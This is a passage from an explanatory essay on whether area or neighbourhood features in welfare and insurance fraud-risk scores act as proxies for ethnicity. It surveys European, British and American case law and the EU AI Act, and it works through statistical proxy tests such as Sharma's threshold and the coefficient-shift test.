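- It had raised everyone's meter, whether or not that customer had ever tampered with one, and had kept the meters up there for years.

The Court of Justice also considered the possibility that the discrimination was only indirect. It accepted that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but said the company would have to prove that the fraud existed and that no milder measure would work. Even then, the judges thought the practice would probably be disproportionate, because it stigmatised a whole district and stopped people from monitoring their own consumption. They left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

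An agency with a fraud-risk score is in a better position than CHEZ in one respect, because a check ends and the neighbours may not notice it, while the pylons were permanent and visible to everyone. But an agency that uses the score in the worked example ignores individual conduct, as CHEZ did. It would also need evidence that overpayments are more common in the district. Old files from investigators who went mostly to that district would be poor evidence, for the same reason that CHEZ's "common knowledge" was.

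The Court of Justice considered neighbourhoods again on 18 December 2025 in *Slagelse* (C-417/23), a case about Danish public housing. According to the court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), Danish law designates an estate as a "transformation area" if it does badly on measures such as unemployment, crime, education and income, and "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of its residents for five years. Landlords and councils must then cut the share of public family housing there by 2030. In Slagelse, a housing association decided to sell 136 homes and ended 17 leases. In Copenhagen, tenants challenged the government's approval of a similar plan.

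Denmark also has "vulnerable areas", which have similar social problems but a smaller share of non-Western residents. Landlords there don't have to reduce public housing. The Court of Justice of the European Union observed that the difference in treatment seemed to depend mainly on the share of immigrants. It asked the Danish court to decide whether this amounted to a distinction by ethnic origin, and gave it guidance.

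Nationality or country of birth alone does not establish someone's ethnic origin. But a criterion can be based on ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups and some residents of the affected areas belong to none of them. Lawmakers' preparatory documents may show what they intended. A higher risk of losing their lease can count as less favourable treatment of tenants, even if they have not yet lost it.

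If the Danish court finds no direct discrimination, it must decide whether the law puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage, and then whether Denmark can justify that. The Court of Justice accepted that integration can be a legitimate aim. The Danish court would still have to check whether the state pursues that aim consistently, given that it leaves out the vulnerable areas, and whether a less harmful measure would work as well. It would also have to weigh the tenants' right to their home.

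*Slagelse* wasn't about fraud, and losing a home is far worse than having to send in payslips. But much of the reasoning carries over to scores:

- The comparison between transformation areas and vulnerable areas is one that an agency can make for itself. It can take two neighbourhoods with the same average income and the same rate of overpayments, one of them mostly white, and see whether the score treats them alike. If it doesn't, the agency will need an explanation that has nothing to do with ethnicity.
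- A higher chance of a check might count as less favourable treatment, even for residents whom nobody has checked yet.
- Emails and design notes matter. A developer who wrote that a postcode profile "picks up the migrant areas" would have given claimants their best evidence.
- An area feature built partly from ethnicity, such as "Ethnicity Central", is riskier than average income.

The Danish Supreme Court (Højesteret) decided a related case on 23 November 2026. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the landlord of Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, told tenants on seven staircases in January 2020 that they would have to move out, because it wanted to get the estate off the government's list. The court's own notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), says that using the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

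The judges reasoned that the criterion separates non-Western immigrants and their descendants from everyone else. Each group contains many ethnic origins, and people of the same origin can be in both. The judges concluded that it "must be regarded as a neutral criterion", according to an Al Jazeera report republished as Dominican Republic Post's *Danish top court's 'ghetto law' ruling supports hardline immigration policy* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the Luxembourg judges' warning that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be based on ethnicity. The Danish High Court appears not to have ruled yet on the tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen, and the two higher courts have given it differing guidance.

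The Helsingør tenants lost on indirect discrimination because the judges had no information about the ethnic background of the people who had to leave. Claimants who want to show that a score sends investigators mostly to one ethnic group will have the same problem if the agency doesn't record ethnicity.

British judges have dealt with the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In the *Roma Rights* case (2004), immigration officers at Prague airport had questioned Roma travellers more closely than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum in Britain. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, even if the generalisation was true. A fraud-risk score that uses addresses will usually avoid a finding of direct discrimination because an address isn't an ethnicity, unless ethnicity was the reason for using addresses.

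*Essop v Home Office* (2017) helps claimants in indirect discrimination cases. Older and ethnic minority staff had failed a civil service promotion test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the staff did not have to explain the difference. Members of group A in the worked example would likewise not have to explain why so many of them live in poor neighbourhoods, but they would have to show that the area feature puts the group at a disadvantage and that they suffered that disadvantage themselves.

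### What the SyRI judgment adds

A court can stop a fraud-risk score without proof of discrimination. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch system for finding welfare fraud. The claimants, who included civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers, relied mainly on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

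SyRI could link 17 categories of data, including records of work, tax, fines, housing, debts and benefits. It produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The government didn't tell people that it had analysed their data unless an investigation followed.

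The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. They objected that the legislation gave nobody a way to check how the system worked, and so whether the intrusion was proportionate. They noted that the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which they didn't consider necessarily wrong in itself. But with so much data and so little openness, they saw a risk that the system would make unintended connections based on low socio-economic status or a migration background. The government didn't appeal.

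The judges couldn't see enough of SyRI to decide whether it discriminated, so they did not find that it had. An agency that keeps its weights secret, as Xantura did, can't expect a court to assume they are harmless. The judgment poses less risk to an agency that scores its own claimants on a few published inputs.

The Hague judges left open whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that computers make alone. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it. Whether this extends to fraud checks depends on whether a check affects the person significantly enough. Asking for one payslip probably doesn't, but suspending someone's rent money clearly does.

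### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few practices and puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. How it treats fraud-risk scores depends on who uses them and for what.

| Use of the score | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A public body assesses whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or grants, reduces, stops or reclaims them | High-risk |
| A bank assesses creditworthiness | High-risk |
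| A bank looks for financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category |
| An insurer assesses risk or sets prices for life or health cover | High-risk |
| An insurer screens home or motor claims for fraud | Not on the high-risk list |
| A tax office selects returns for an administrative audit | Not high-risk under the law enforcement category |

The fraud exception is part of the credit-scoring category, so a benefit agency can't use it. An agency would be unwise to rely on the argument that its score only decides whom to check and that a caseworker decides who is entitled. The wording leaves some room for this argument, but the purpose of the check is to find out whether the person is entitled, and the agency may then reduce the benefit or reclaim money. The Act also has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, but it doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, as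 fraud-risk scores do.

A supplier could also argue that a simple weighted sum of inputs isn't AI, because the Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. This is harder to argue when the weights come from past cases, though there is still some dispute about whether basic statistical models count as AI.

The supplier of a high-risk system has to examine the training data for bias and document how the system works, among other duties. The agency has to arrange human oversight and tell people that it is using the system on them. A public body also has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the system, including which groups the system is likely to affect. For an area feature, that means looking at who lives in the areas with high scores.

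These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date for benefits, credit and insurance to 2 December 2027. Public bodies with older systems have until 2 August 2030. An agency that starts using a score now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers rating people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. The European Commission's guidelines from that month give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from characteristics with no apparent link to it, such as a spouse's ethnic origin or having an internet connection. The example doesn't mention neighbourhood income, but the guidelines suggest that an agency should be able to explain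 why an input is relevant to overpayments, beyond showing a correlation.

Another ban covers predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. Benefit fraud is a crime, so a score meant to predict fraud from age, family type and address alone would come close to breaching this ban. A score that estimates overpayments from the contents of a claim is less likely to breach it.

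### What a British public body must do first

Section 149 of the Equality Act requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *Bridges* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The supplier wouldn't reveal what was in its training data. The judges accepted that it might have good commercial reasons, but found that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through someone independent, that the software wasn't biased by race or sex, as the duty required.

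Councils that bought risk-based verification software are in a closely similar position. A council that didn't know how much weight "Ethnicity Central" carried in the score couldn't have properly considered its effect on ethnic minorities. Ticking "no impact" with no explanation, as Cherwell's official did, would be a weak defence if a claimant asked a court to review the policy. The claimant would only have to show that the council hadn't made a serious attempt to find out whether the score was biased.

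### The United States after the federal retreat

American law on disparate impact began with employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't require a high school diploma and test scores that excluded many Black applicants and were unrelated to the job. Whether the same rule applies to a fraud-risk score depends on who uses the score.

Benefit agencies mostly spend federal money, so Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to them. Federal departments included disparate-impact rules in their Title VI regulations, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private people can't sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the government. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. The Justice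 Department deleted them from its own Title VI regulations that December. An American who thinks a welfare agency targets Black neighbourhoods would now generally have to prove under federal law that it did so intentionally, though state law may offer more protection.

Homeowners and borrowers have more options. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and neither an executive order nor a regulator can overturn that. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation, which would leave the details to judges. The consumer finance regulator proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules on credit. Private lawsuits over housing therefore remain possible, but lenders face much less risk of federal enforcement than before.

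*Huskey v. State Farm* is the American lawsuit closest to the subject. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, claimed for hail damage to her roof and faced long delays and repeated demands for paperwork. She sued State Farm in December 2022, alleging that its automated tools for spotting suspicious claims subject Black homeowners to more scrutiny. The plaintiffs had no access to the tools, so they relied on a survey of about 800 homeowners in the Midwest, in which Black customers of State Farm were 39% more likely than white ones to report having to submit extra paperwork.

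State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. In September 2023 the judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to go ahead, because handling insurance claims can be a service connected with housing. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough, and did not find that State Farm had discriminated. A survey also can't show whether Black and white customers had similar insurance claims. But the ruling does mean that extra checks can be a legal harm even when the insurer eventually pays.

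Some states regulate insurers directly. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits. Outside data includes location, and the law covers claims handling as well as pricing, so it applies to fraud screening. Under the law, discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait and lead to disproportionately bad results for that group, beyond what the data's link to insurance risk can explain.

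The regulator then writes detailed rules for one type of insurance at a time. Its governance rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and it extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. It has also drafted a statistical test for life insurers. The statute also applies to home insurers, but the regulator has not written detailed rules for them.

The New York Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter in July 2024 on how insurers should use outside data and AI in underwriting and pricing. The department expects insurers to check whether the data produce disproportionate adverse effects on a protected group. If they do, the insurer must have a legitimate reason for using them and look for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same need. The letter doesn't cover fraud checks, but an insurer could apply the same procedure to them at little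 cost and would be better prepared for a case like Huskey's.

### Working through the justification test

The tests in France, the EU and Britain have the same basic structure, and an organisation can work through them before it adopts an area feature. The steps below apply them to the score in the worked example.

1. Ask why anyone proposed the feature. If the reason was that it would reach an ethnic group, the organisation should stop, because under European and British law it can't justify that.
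2. Measure the disadvantage. The score picks 10% of group A, the ethnic minority, and 3.75% of group B, and a court would very probably call this a particular disadvantage. In France, the agency would have to go on to the next steps even if the two rates were equal, because address is a protected ground.
3. State the aim and prove the problem. Finding overpayments is a legitimate aim, but after *CHEZ* the agency needs evidence that they are more common in the areas it targets. Random checks in both kinds of neighbourhood would supply it.
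4. Check that the feature serves the aim consistently. Under *Slagelse*, an agency would have trouble explaining why it targets a poor district with many immigrants and leaves alone a poor rural one with as many overpayments.
5. Look for something less harmful that works as well. The obvious candidate is a score based on the claimant's own file. Simpler forms or a reminder letter might also prevent some of the overpayments. If one of these finds or prevents as much, the area feature fails here.
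6. Weigh what remains. Even if nothing else works as well, the burden may be too great for the gain.

The agency in the example would have most to explain at the last step. Suppose it made 3,250 of its checks in poor neighbourhoods and 1,750 elsewhere. It would find about 410 overpayments instead of 500, so it could reject this option at step 5 as less effective. But the number of checks on group A would fall from 2,000 to 1,500, and the number on group A members who had been paid correctly would fall from 1,800 to 1,360. The agency would therefore have to argue that finding about 90 more overpayments justifies 440 more checks on minority claimants who have done nothing wrong. Its case would be reasonable if the checks were short letters and the overpayments were large, but poor if the checks were home visits that left people without rent money while they waited.

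The legal systems differ in who has to prove what. Under the Race Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove that it didn't discriminate or that it had a sufficient justification. In the usual American approach, the claimant has to prove the disparity and trace it to a specific practice. If the organisation then gives a valid reason, the claimant has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, which is hard to do without seeing the model.

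A British agency accused of indirect discrimination may put forward a justification that it thought of only after the claim arrived, though judges tend to be sceptical of these. But it has to meet the duty in section 149 before it decides to use the score.

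## Testing whether an area feature is a proxy

Where housing is segregated, leaving ethnicity out of a score is a weak defence against an accusation of discrimination. The score in the worked example uses only the neighbourhood, yet group A receives 2,000 of the 5,000 checks while making up only a fifth of the claimants. Group A accounts for 40% of the claimants in poor neighbourhoods and 11% of those elsewhere, so selecting people by neighbourhood partly selects them by group, even if nobody intended that.

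Some of the gap would remain under any accurate score. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that if an outcome is more common in one group, a sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference even without data on who belongs to the group. In the example, 8% of group A and 6.1% of group B have an overpayment. An agency that knew about every overpayment in advance would check people in group A about 1.3 times as often as people in group B, compared with 2.7 times as often under the area score.

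### One revealing input, or several together

In Weerts and colleagues' terms, a simple proxy is a single input that reveals the group, and a complex proxy is a set of inputs that reveals it only in combination. They give the example of a boys' school that later began to admit girls. Attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone is even weaker evidence. But anyone who attended and is old enough to have left before girls were admitted must be a man.

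Such combinations are hard to foresee. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, describe one in a well-known set of German credit records. The records contained no single women borrowing to buy a car, so any car buyer listed as single was a man.

Something similar could happen with an area feature. In the worked example, 40% of people in poor neighbourhoods belong to group A. Suppose that 16,000 claimants have four or more children, and that 35% of them are in group A. A developer who looked at the inputs one at a time might not find either figure alarming. But suppose also that 6,000 of these large families live in poor neighbourhoods, and that 80% of those are in group A. A score that lets the effect of one input depend on another could give extra points to large families in poor neighbourhoods. Xantura's model used both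 the number of children and a postcode profile, and nobody outside the firm knows what the two revealed together.

The usual way to look for complex proxies is to train a second model to predict ethnicity from all the inputs to the score. If its predictions are accurate, the score could treat ethnic groups differently. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for both, because a simple model may miss a pattern that a more flexible score could use. They also warn that anyone who tests enough combinations of inputs and subgroups will find some that reveal a group by chance. An agency can guard against this by checking each finding on claims it left out of the search.

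### Competing definitions

People who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether an input is a proxy. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared the definitions in earlier work and concluded that none of them was clearly the right one. He distinguishes the claim that zip code (the American postcode) is a proxy for race in lending from the similar-sounding claim that a credit-scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. Someone can show that zip code and race are correlated without looking at any model, but showing that a model uses zip code in place of race requires knowing something about the model.

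**The feature predicts the group.** This is the weakest definition, and researchers call the property "proxy capacity". Neighbourhood clearly has some in the worked example, but so does almost everything else, because very few facts about people are completely unrelated to their ethnicity. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell mutation. The result is associated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell disease isn't using it as a stand-in for race.

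An area feature that could act as a proxy does no harm unless the score uses it. To test this, Weerts and colleagues suggest changing only the suspect input in a person's file and running the score again. In the worked example, changing a claimant's neighbourhood from a poor one to another cuts the score from 0.10 to 0.05, and the claimant is no longer a candidate for a check. In a score with better inputs, the same change might make no difference, because the developer's method may have given the neighbourhood no weight.

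**The feature predicts fraud only because it predicts the group.** The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed the best-known version of this definition. For example, an insurer that may not use genetic tests might instead charge more to members of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs only because it reveals who has the gene. By contrast, an employer might judge applicants by their vocabulary. If education both widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, the employer will reject religious applicants more often. Prince and Schwarcz would call that ordinary indirect discrimination, because vocabulary is useful as a sign of education, not religion.

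Economists at the US Federal Reserve used a strict form of the definition, by which a feature is a proxy only if it doesn't help predict the outcome once you know the group. The neighbourhood in the worked example isn't a proxy under their definition, because in both group A and group B the rate of overpayments is 10% in poor neighbourhoods and 5% elsewhere. Prince and Schwarcz ask only whether the feature gets its usefulness "at least in part" from its link with the group, so many more features count as proxies.

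Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) use a diagram with arrows running from causes to their effects. A proxy is a variable downstream of the protected characteristic that people have decided should not affect the score. Proxy discrimination occurs if changing the proxy would change the prediction, because the protected characteristic can then affect the score through the proxy.

Under this definition, it matters how people came to live where they do. If landlords in other districts turned group A away, ethnicity affected the address, and the address can be a proxy. If instead a mill recruited workers from one region abroad and housed them nearby, a family's place of origin would explain both its ethnicity and its address, and neither would cause the other. The address would then not be a proxy, even though the statistics for the two towns could be identical. Tschantz thinks this conflicts with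 how most people use the word, since they call something a proxy if it predicts something else well, whatever the reason.

Kilbertus and colleagues also count indirect effects. If living in a poor neighbourhood makes it harder to find steady work, then moving a family there would change its earnings record as well as its address. A score that uses earnings but not the address would still respond to the move. This is a serious objection to just deleting the area feature, but an agency can rarely show which factors cause which, and it can't move families to test this.

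### Correlation and what it misses

The easiest tests measure how strongly the feature is associated with the group. Correlation, ignoring its sign, runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). In the worked example, the correlation between living in a poor neighbourhood and belonging to group A is 0.33. Another common test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Here, knowing the neighbourhood removes about a tenth of the uncertainty about whether a claimant is in group A. Although both figures sound small, a score based on this neighbourhood feature selects group A for checks 2.7 times as often as group B.

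An average can also hide a single value that reveals the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues tested a file of 48,842 Americans from the 1994 census for inputs that might reveal sex. The strongest candidate, the person's relationship to the householder, scored only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were men. The overall score was low because the other answers, such as "own child", are only weakly related to sex. Weerts and colleagues recommend also looking at a plain table of counts, which would show the problem at once.

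Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, shows the same weakness with invented data. For one feature, a band near the middle of the range held a tenth of the records, and about four in five people in that band belonged to a group that made up a fifth of the population. The correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02. For another feature, the group's share peaked at about the same level but rose steadily towards the peak, and the correlation was 0.57.

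Neighbourhood income could easily be a proxy for ethnicity even when the two are barely correlated. If a minority lives mainly in middle-income districts, the correlation may be close to zero, but a score that adds points for that income band will still send investigators to the minority.

### Looking for the highest share

Sharma's own test looks for the most revealing part of the feature. The tester divides its values into regions, such as the types in a postcode profile or ten equal bands of neighbourhood income, and works out what share of the people in each region belongs to the group. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest of these shares reaches a threshold T:

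T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population. The Bayes factor B measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance that a member of the group falls in the region, divided by the chance that a non-member does.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule for odds. Before you know where a claimant lives, the odds that they are in the group are π to 1 − π, and learning the region multiplies those odds by B. T is the resulting share of group members in the region, so choosing a value of B sets the threshold for groups of any size. If the threshold were instead fixed at 95% for every group, B would have to be 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so the test would hardly ever detect a proxy for a small minority.

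In the worked example, 60% of group A lives in poor neighbourhoods (12,000 of 20,000), compared with 22.5% of group B (18,000 of 80,000). The ratio B is 0.60/0.225, or 2.67. With π at 0.20, the formula gives a threshold of 40%, which equals group A's share of the residents of poor neighbourhoods. B is also the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, because selection under this score depends only on neighbourhood.

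Whether 2.67 is too high depends on the value of B the agency chooses. Sharma illustrates the test with two values. If B is 3, which statisticians conventionally treat as the lowest level worth reporting, T is 42.9% and the feature narrowly passes. If B is 19, T is 82.6% and the feature passes easily.

The result also depends on the size of the regions. Suppose that 2,000 of the claimants in poor neighbourhoods live on one estate, and 1,400 of them are in group A. If the estate is tested as its own region, it has a share of 70% and a B of 9.3, although the claimants and the score have not changed. If the whole country were one region, the highest share would be π, and if every person were a region, it would be 100%. Very small regions also produce high shares by chance. Sharma deals with this by using a cautious low estimate for each region and, in one test, ignoring values that fewer than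 30 people had. An agency should use the areas that its score distinguishes, and choose them before it sees the results.

Sharma tried the test on the same census file, with B set at 19. It identified "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also identified several countries of birth as proxies for the census category "Asian-Pacific Islander", including the Philippines, since 95% of people born there were in that category. Mutual information had ranked birth in the United States above all of these because it almost rules the category out, with only 1% of people born there belonging to it.

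The main weakness is that each organisation chooses its own B. Sharma suggests basing it on features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, but a firm could choose a level at which all its features pass. Sharma works for Upstart, an American lending platform, which paid for the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, including one for adjusting a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A low B also causes problems. In Californian census data with B at 3, having no high school diploma counted as a proxy for the category "some other race", because that group made up 29% of people without a diploma and the threshold was 28%. Since the threshold is so arbitrary, an agency would do better to publish the value of B for each feature and group than to announce that everything passed.

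The test has two other limits. It examines one feature at a time, so at a B of 3 it would pass both neighbourhood and family size in the example above, although B for large families in poor neighbourhoods is 16. It also doesn't work when the agency has estimated people's ethnicity from their addresses, because the estimate already contains the feature being tested.

### Adding ethnicity and watching the weight

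These association tests don't use information about overpayments, so they can't show why an area feature is useful. Pope and Sydnor (2011) studied this problem for features such as zip codes and credit scores in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, aiming to remove the proxy effect while keeping the accuracy. Their method for detecting the effect is now usually called the coefficient-shift test.

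It relies on regression, a method that estimates how much each input adds to an outcome when the other inputs stay the same. That amount is the input's coefficient. The tester runs the regression without ethnicity and then again with it:

overpaid = a + b × (poor neighbourhood)

overpaid = a′ + b′ × (poor neighbourhood) + c × (group A)

If b′ is smaller than b, part of the neighbourhood coefficient in the version without ethnicity reflected ethnicity. The shift, b − b′, equals c multiplied by the difference in group A's share between poor neighbourhoods and elsewhere, which is 28.6 percentage points in the worked example. So the test finds a shift only if that share differs and the group also predicts overpayments among people in the same kind of neighbourhood.

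The table applies the test to the worked example and to two variations on it.

| What overpayments depend on | Rate in poor neighbourhoods | Rate elsewhere | Coefficient without ethnicity | Coefficient with ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only (the original example) | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Group only (12% in A, 5% in B, wherever they live) | 7.8% | 5.8% | 2 points | 0 |
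| Both (5% in B, plus 7 points for group A and 3 for a poor neighbourhood) | 10.8% | 5.8% | 5 points | 3 points |

The group-only case could arise if the agency sent its letters only in the majority language, so that people in group A made more mistakes wherever they lived. Checks in poor neighbourhoods would find mistakes at a rate of 7.8%, against 6.4% for random checks, because a larger share of the people there belong to group A. The agency might wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood itself mattered. Adding ethnicity to the regression would reduce the neighbourhood coefficient to zero.

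Without data on ethnicity, the case with both causes looks the same as the original example, with a gap of 5 points. Only an agency that knows claimants' ethnicity can find out that 2 of those points come from the link with group A.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this logic to car insurance in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study requested by Congress. Insurers calculate these scores from people's credit histories and use them to set premiums. In its summary, the FTC reported that the scores predicted claims well, and that African-Americans and Hispanics tended to have lower scores and so probably paid more. It also tested whether the scores worked by standing in for race, ethnicity or neighbourhood income. Apparently they did so very little. According to Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007), the link between scores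 and claims stayed strong when the regressions also included all three.

The insurers' trade association, the AIA, used this finding in a letter, quoting the FTC's conclusion that the scores "do not act solely as a proxy" for race, ethnicity or income, since they also separate high-risk from low-risk customers inside each group. Not being solely a proxy is a very low standard. In the bottom row of the table above, the neighbourhood also predicts overpayments within each group, so it meets that standard too, even though two-fifths of its weight comes from ethnicity. A regulator needs to know how far the coefficient moved, as well as whether any of it was left.

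The FTC's data were also open to challenge. insideARM, a trade news site, reported that they came from five insurers with 27% of the market, and that one of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set". The Consumer Federation of America (2007) complained that the report buried the possibility that other factors explained the link between scores and risk. That is a fair criticism of any regression, because adding ethnicity shows how much of the weight ethnicity explains but not what explains the rest.

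In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator put the same test into its draft rule for life insurers. An insurer would run the two regressions, and the regulator would treat a shift in the coefficient on any non-traditional variable as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

The test works poorly when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Tschantz describes a common type of regression that splits the weight equally between two such inputs. Adding the second input then halves the first one's coefficient, so whichever input the tester starts with can look like a proxy for the other. Another common type may give all the weight to one of them, more or less arbitrarily. If almost everyone in some neighbourhoods belongs to one group, the tester will have to use other knowledge to decide whether the neighbourhood or the group matters.

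### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

A coefficient can also shift by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a shift chance would produce. Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the usual calculation is wrong when the outcome is the output of an algorithm. They used car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected from 34 companies in 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, the average quote was $482 a year, about 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Average insurance losses in those zip codes were only about 12% higher, according to state figures.

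Huang and Hooker first compared prices in zip codes with similar losses, allowing separately for Chicago. All 34 companies charged more in the minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year. To pass, a company had to show that the gap was within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and that the ratio between the prices was within a further limit. This puts the burden of proof on the company. A company with too little data would get a result of "insufficient information", whereas it would pass an ordinary significance test because nobody could prove a gap.

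They then ran the coefficient-shift test on the zip code's average losses, the variable they thought most likely to stand in for race. Ordinary formulas are designed for outcomes that contain some chance, as overpayments do. A quote contains none, since the same driver at the same address always gets the same price from the same company. The regression's unexplained part is the error from approximating a complicated price formula with a simple equation.

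The larger mistake lay in comparing the two regressions. The standard formula treats them as independent and adds up their uncertainties. But both use the same quotes, so their errors are nearly identical and mostly cancel out when you subtract one coefficient from the other. Someone can weigh a coat by standing on the bathroom scales with it on and then with it off. If the scales read three kilos too high, they do so both times, and the answer for the coat is still right. In symbols:

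variance of the shift = variance of b + variance of b′ − 2 × covariance of b and b′

The standard formula leaves out the last term. When Huang and Hooker included it, the estimated error of the shift fell by 92% on average. If the two coefficients are about equally uncertain, a fall that large means the correlation between them is over 0.99.

In the table, z is the shift divided by its estimated error. A company's result counted as statistically significant if z was above 1.645.

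| Company | Shift in coefficient | z, standard formula | z, corrected formula | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
| Geico Indemnity | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group Property & Casualty | 9.3% | 0.96 | 11.59 | No |

None of the 34 companies had a significant shift under the standard formula, but all of them did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 whose coefficient had also moved by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. Because every company passed the significance test after the correction, that threshold alone determined which ones were flagged. A 9% threshold would also have flagged Metropolitan Group. A regulator that adopts the corrected formula will therefore have to decide how large a shift matters, and should do so before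 seeing the data.

The 16 flags are weaker evidence against the companies than they may appear. The test used the state's figures for average losses in each zip code from 2012 to 2014, but the quotes date from 2017. Huang and Hooker couldn't see the companies' own loss records and territories, which the companies used to set prices, and their simple equation for comparing prices explained only about 44% of the variation on average. Some of the apparent effect of race may come from a legitimate factor that they had to leave out. The insurance industry made a similar complaint about ProPublica's original analysis. The 34 results also aren't independent, because several companies belong to the same insurer. For example, the estimated price gaps for two State Farm companies are identical.

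Huang and Hooker had no data on any driver's race, only on whether most residents of the zip code were white. A Black and a white resident of the same zip code who both matched the imaginary driver's profile would get the same quote. The study can show that companies charge more in places where minorities live, but not how much more minority drivers pay on average, which depends on who buys insurance there and on their cars and driving records. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not a final verdict on any insurer.

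A benefit agency could do better, because it has individual files and its checks show who was overpaid. It should run the test on the results of those checks, ideally random ones, and not on the score. If a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, a regression of the score on all those inputs will fit perfectly, so adding ethnicity won't change the coefficients. The agency will then find no proxy effect, however the developer chose the weights. In Illinois the test could detect an effect in the prices only because the researchers didn't have the companies' full list of inputs. When the outcome is actual overpayments, the ordinary standard-error formulas for each regression are less of a problem, but the two regressions still share their data, so the agency should include the covariance between their estimates.

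### What follows from a positive result

If an area feature fails Sharma's test, the score could single out the group, and the agency should find out whether it does. It can change the neighbourhood in a sample of files and count how many people cross the cut-off for a check. If few do, the feature is probably harmless in that score, though that might change when the score is next updated.

A shift in the coefficient is stronger evidence, because it shows that part of the feature's weight comes from ethnicity. It doesn't show that anyone intended this, or that the score is unlawful. Weerts and colleagues conclude from European case law that using an input amounts to direct discrimination only if its link with the protected characteristic is close to certain. In the example, most people in the poor neighbourhoods are in group B, but the link is much weaker than that.

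*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) proposes a way to find where a program uses a proxy. But its definition of discrimination also requires the particular use to be inappropriate, and people have to make that judgement.

A negative result is easier to misuse. The area score in the worked example passes Sharma's test at a B of 3, and its coefficient doesn't change. Yet it selects 9.8% of the correctly paid people in group A for a check and 3.6% of those in group B. The tests are meant to detect whether the neighbourhood stands in for ethnicity, and here it doesn't, because overpayments are more common in poor neighbourhoods for both groups. That may help the agency justify the feature, but correctly paid people in group A still get more than their share of the checks. Weerts and colleagues designed their tests to raise warnings, and they worry that developers will treat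 such tests as a certificate.

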